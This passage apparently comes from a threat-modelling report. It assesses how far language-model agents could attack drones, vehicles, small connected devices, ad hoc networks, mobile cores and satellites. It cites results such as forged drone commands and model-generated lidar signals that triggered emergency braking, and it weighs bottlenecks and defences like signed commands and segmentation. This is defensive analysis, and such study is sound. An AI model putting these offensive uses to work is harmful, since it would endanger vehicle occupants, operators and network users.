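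These figures are very different from those in the interception study, where six general-purpose systems all scored 0%, but the tasks also differed. Net-GPT's developers built it for this one job, while the other systems had to choose their own tools and work out what was happening. Net-GPT is also closer to a component than to a full LLM agent, since others had already decided what to attack and how. It is therefore evidence that a model can help forge messages on a live link, but not that an agent could set up the whole attack.

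It's unclear what 95% accuracy means for a long session. If each packet independently had a 95% chance of being right, a sequence of 20 would have only a 36% chance of being entirely right. At ten packets a second, half an hour of traffic would include about 900 wrong packets. The session must have continued despite many errors, or the errors must have been in parts of the message that the receiver didn't check. Radio links often lose or damage packets, so a drone can't treat every fault as an attack.

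A drone operator can block forged commands fairly directly by having the ground station sign each command with a secret key and the drone reject unsigned ones. A model that predicts a command perfectly still can't produce the signature without the key. The attacker would need to steal the key or find a flaw in the software, which is a different attack and usually takes longer.

The arrangement also makes the attacker depend on several connections. The hostile drone has to stay within range of its victim, the ground station and the server that runs the model. It could carry a small model itself, but a powerful graphics processor would drain its battery. Many small drones can fly for only about half an hour, which may be close to the longest session the attacker could use.

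Xu and colleagues report that false sensor signals created by a language model triggered emergency braking in 82% of attempts in a testbed. The signals targeted a driver-assistance system that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The result is serious if it holds up, because needless braking at high speed can cause a crash. But the model's role was to create the signals, so the attack didn't depend on how fast it could respond on the road. Xu and colleagues also cite HackerGPT, a customised model that writes scripts for attacking vehicle systems.

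Neither example shows an agent breaking into a vehicle, moving between its systems and adapting when something goes wrong. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping a vehicle's critical systems separate and checking traffic between the layers. This would make those steps harder, much as segmentation does in an office network, and would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

### Small devices and changing routes

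Cameras, sensors and household appliances are often easy to break into, because owners leave the factory password in place and manufacturers stop issuing updates. In 2016 the Mirai worm took over hundreds of thousands of devices without an agent, using a short list of default passwords. An agent would help attackers most with devices that such a list can't unlock. It could look for a new flaw in one popular camera, and an ordinary program could then use the flaw on every camera of the same model. The language model would need to succeed only once, so its speed and cost would hardly limit the rest of the attack.

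Small devices are less useful to an agent as a base for attacks. Few have the programs an agent normally uses or enough memory to run a language model, which is why the Toronto worm had to run its model on larger machines. Xu and colleagues suggest putting detection in gateways, the machines that connect small devices to the rest of the network, because the devices are usually too weak to run it. A gateway is also a good place to block connections that a camera or thermostat does not need.

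In an ad hoc network, an agent can lose its route between commands. If a message must cross five links that each work 90% of the time, independently of the others, the route is open about 59% of the time. The agent can retry, and the network may find another path, so lost routes mostly slow the attack. The attack could end if the agent's only foothold is on a device that moves out of range. Movement could also help an intruder by carrying a captured device into a new network.

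Xu and colleagues expect agents in such networks to create many false participants that could disrupt routing or eavesdrop. Language models might make these participants more convincing, but ordinary software can already create them in large numbers. The defences Xu and colleagues propose, such as cryptographic proof of identity and spare routes, don't depend on whether a model is involved. Showing what an agent adds would require an experiment that compares it with an ordinary program on the same moving network.

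### Mobile operators and satellites

In a mobile network, the phones move, but the core that checks subscribers' identities and directs their calls and data runs on fixed servers. Many of these are ordinary machines running ordinary operating systems, so an intruder in the core would face much the same problems as in an office or a private cloud, at least until it had to use the operator's specialised signalling. The office tests are probably the best available guide to the attack before that point, but they can't show how well an agent would handle the signalling or how quickly the operator's staff would notice the intrusion.

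An attacker who wants one person's phone has little reason to go through the mobile operator's core network. The Android malware PROMPTSPY, for example, ran on the phone and could use its internet connection. Such an attack depends more on which apps the owner chooses than on the operator's network.

Satellite delay isn't much of an obstacle. A geostationary satellite stays about 36,000 kilometres above one point on the equator. A message sent through it and the reply take about half a second together, less time than a model takes to respond. The round trip through a low satellite is much faster, but a single ground station may be in contact with the satellite for only about ten minutes before it passes below the horizon.

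Those short passes could make an attack take longer. The earlier example of 80 turns at 30 seconds each needs 40 minutes of contact, or four full passes. With a satellite that circles the Earth every 95 minutes, four passes would take almost five hours, even if the station saw it on four orbits in a row. An operator with many ground stations can stay in contact for longer, and so could an intruder who had taken over the operator's systems.

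Attackers have already found it easier to start with a satellite network's ground systems. In 2022, just as Russia invaded Ukraine, they used a management network on the ground to disable tens of thousands of modems that relied on a Viasat satellite. The satellite itself kept working. An agent could attempt the same kind of attack with the skills that the office ranges measure, so satellite operators should probably focus first on protecting their office and management computers.

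### The likeliest bottleneck in each network

The results of these comparisons differ by network, and most are based more on reasoning than on tests. In the table, the evidence is "moderate" if somebody has tested agents on that kind of attack, "weak" if the tests cover only part of such an attack, and "inferred" if the judgement is based on calculations or on results from other networks.

| Network | Limit likeliest to bind | Evidence |
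|---|---|---|
| Industrial control | Getting from the office side to the controllers, then knowing what each controller does | Moderate for the crossing, since two models stalled in the IT part of Cooling Tower; inferred for knowledge of the plant |
| Small connected devices | Tools, because the devices have little memory and few programs | Weak: the Toronto worm had to run its model on larger machines |
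| Vehicles on the road | Response time, unless the attacker has prepared the action or can stay in range | Weak: one testbed result, for signals a model had created |
| Drones | Connections, because the attacker has to stay near the victim and keep a link to the model | Weak: Net-GPT's figures cover forged messages on one link |
| Ad hoc networks | Connections, because routes and footholds can disappear | Inferred from the calculation for five links |
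| Underwater networks | Connections, because links are slow and carry little data | Inferred from the speed of sound and the capacity of acoustic links |
| Mobile operators' cores | Detection and segmentation, as in an office, and possibly tools for signalling | Inferred from tests on office networks |
| Satellites | Access to the ground systems that control them | Inferred from the attack on Viasat, which did not need an agent |
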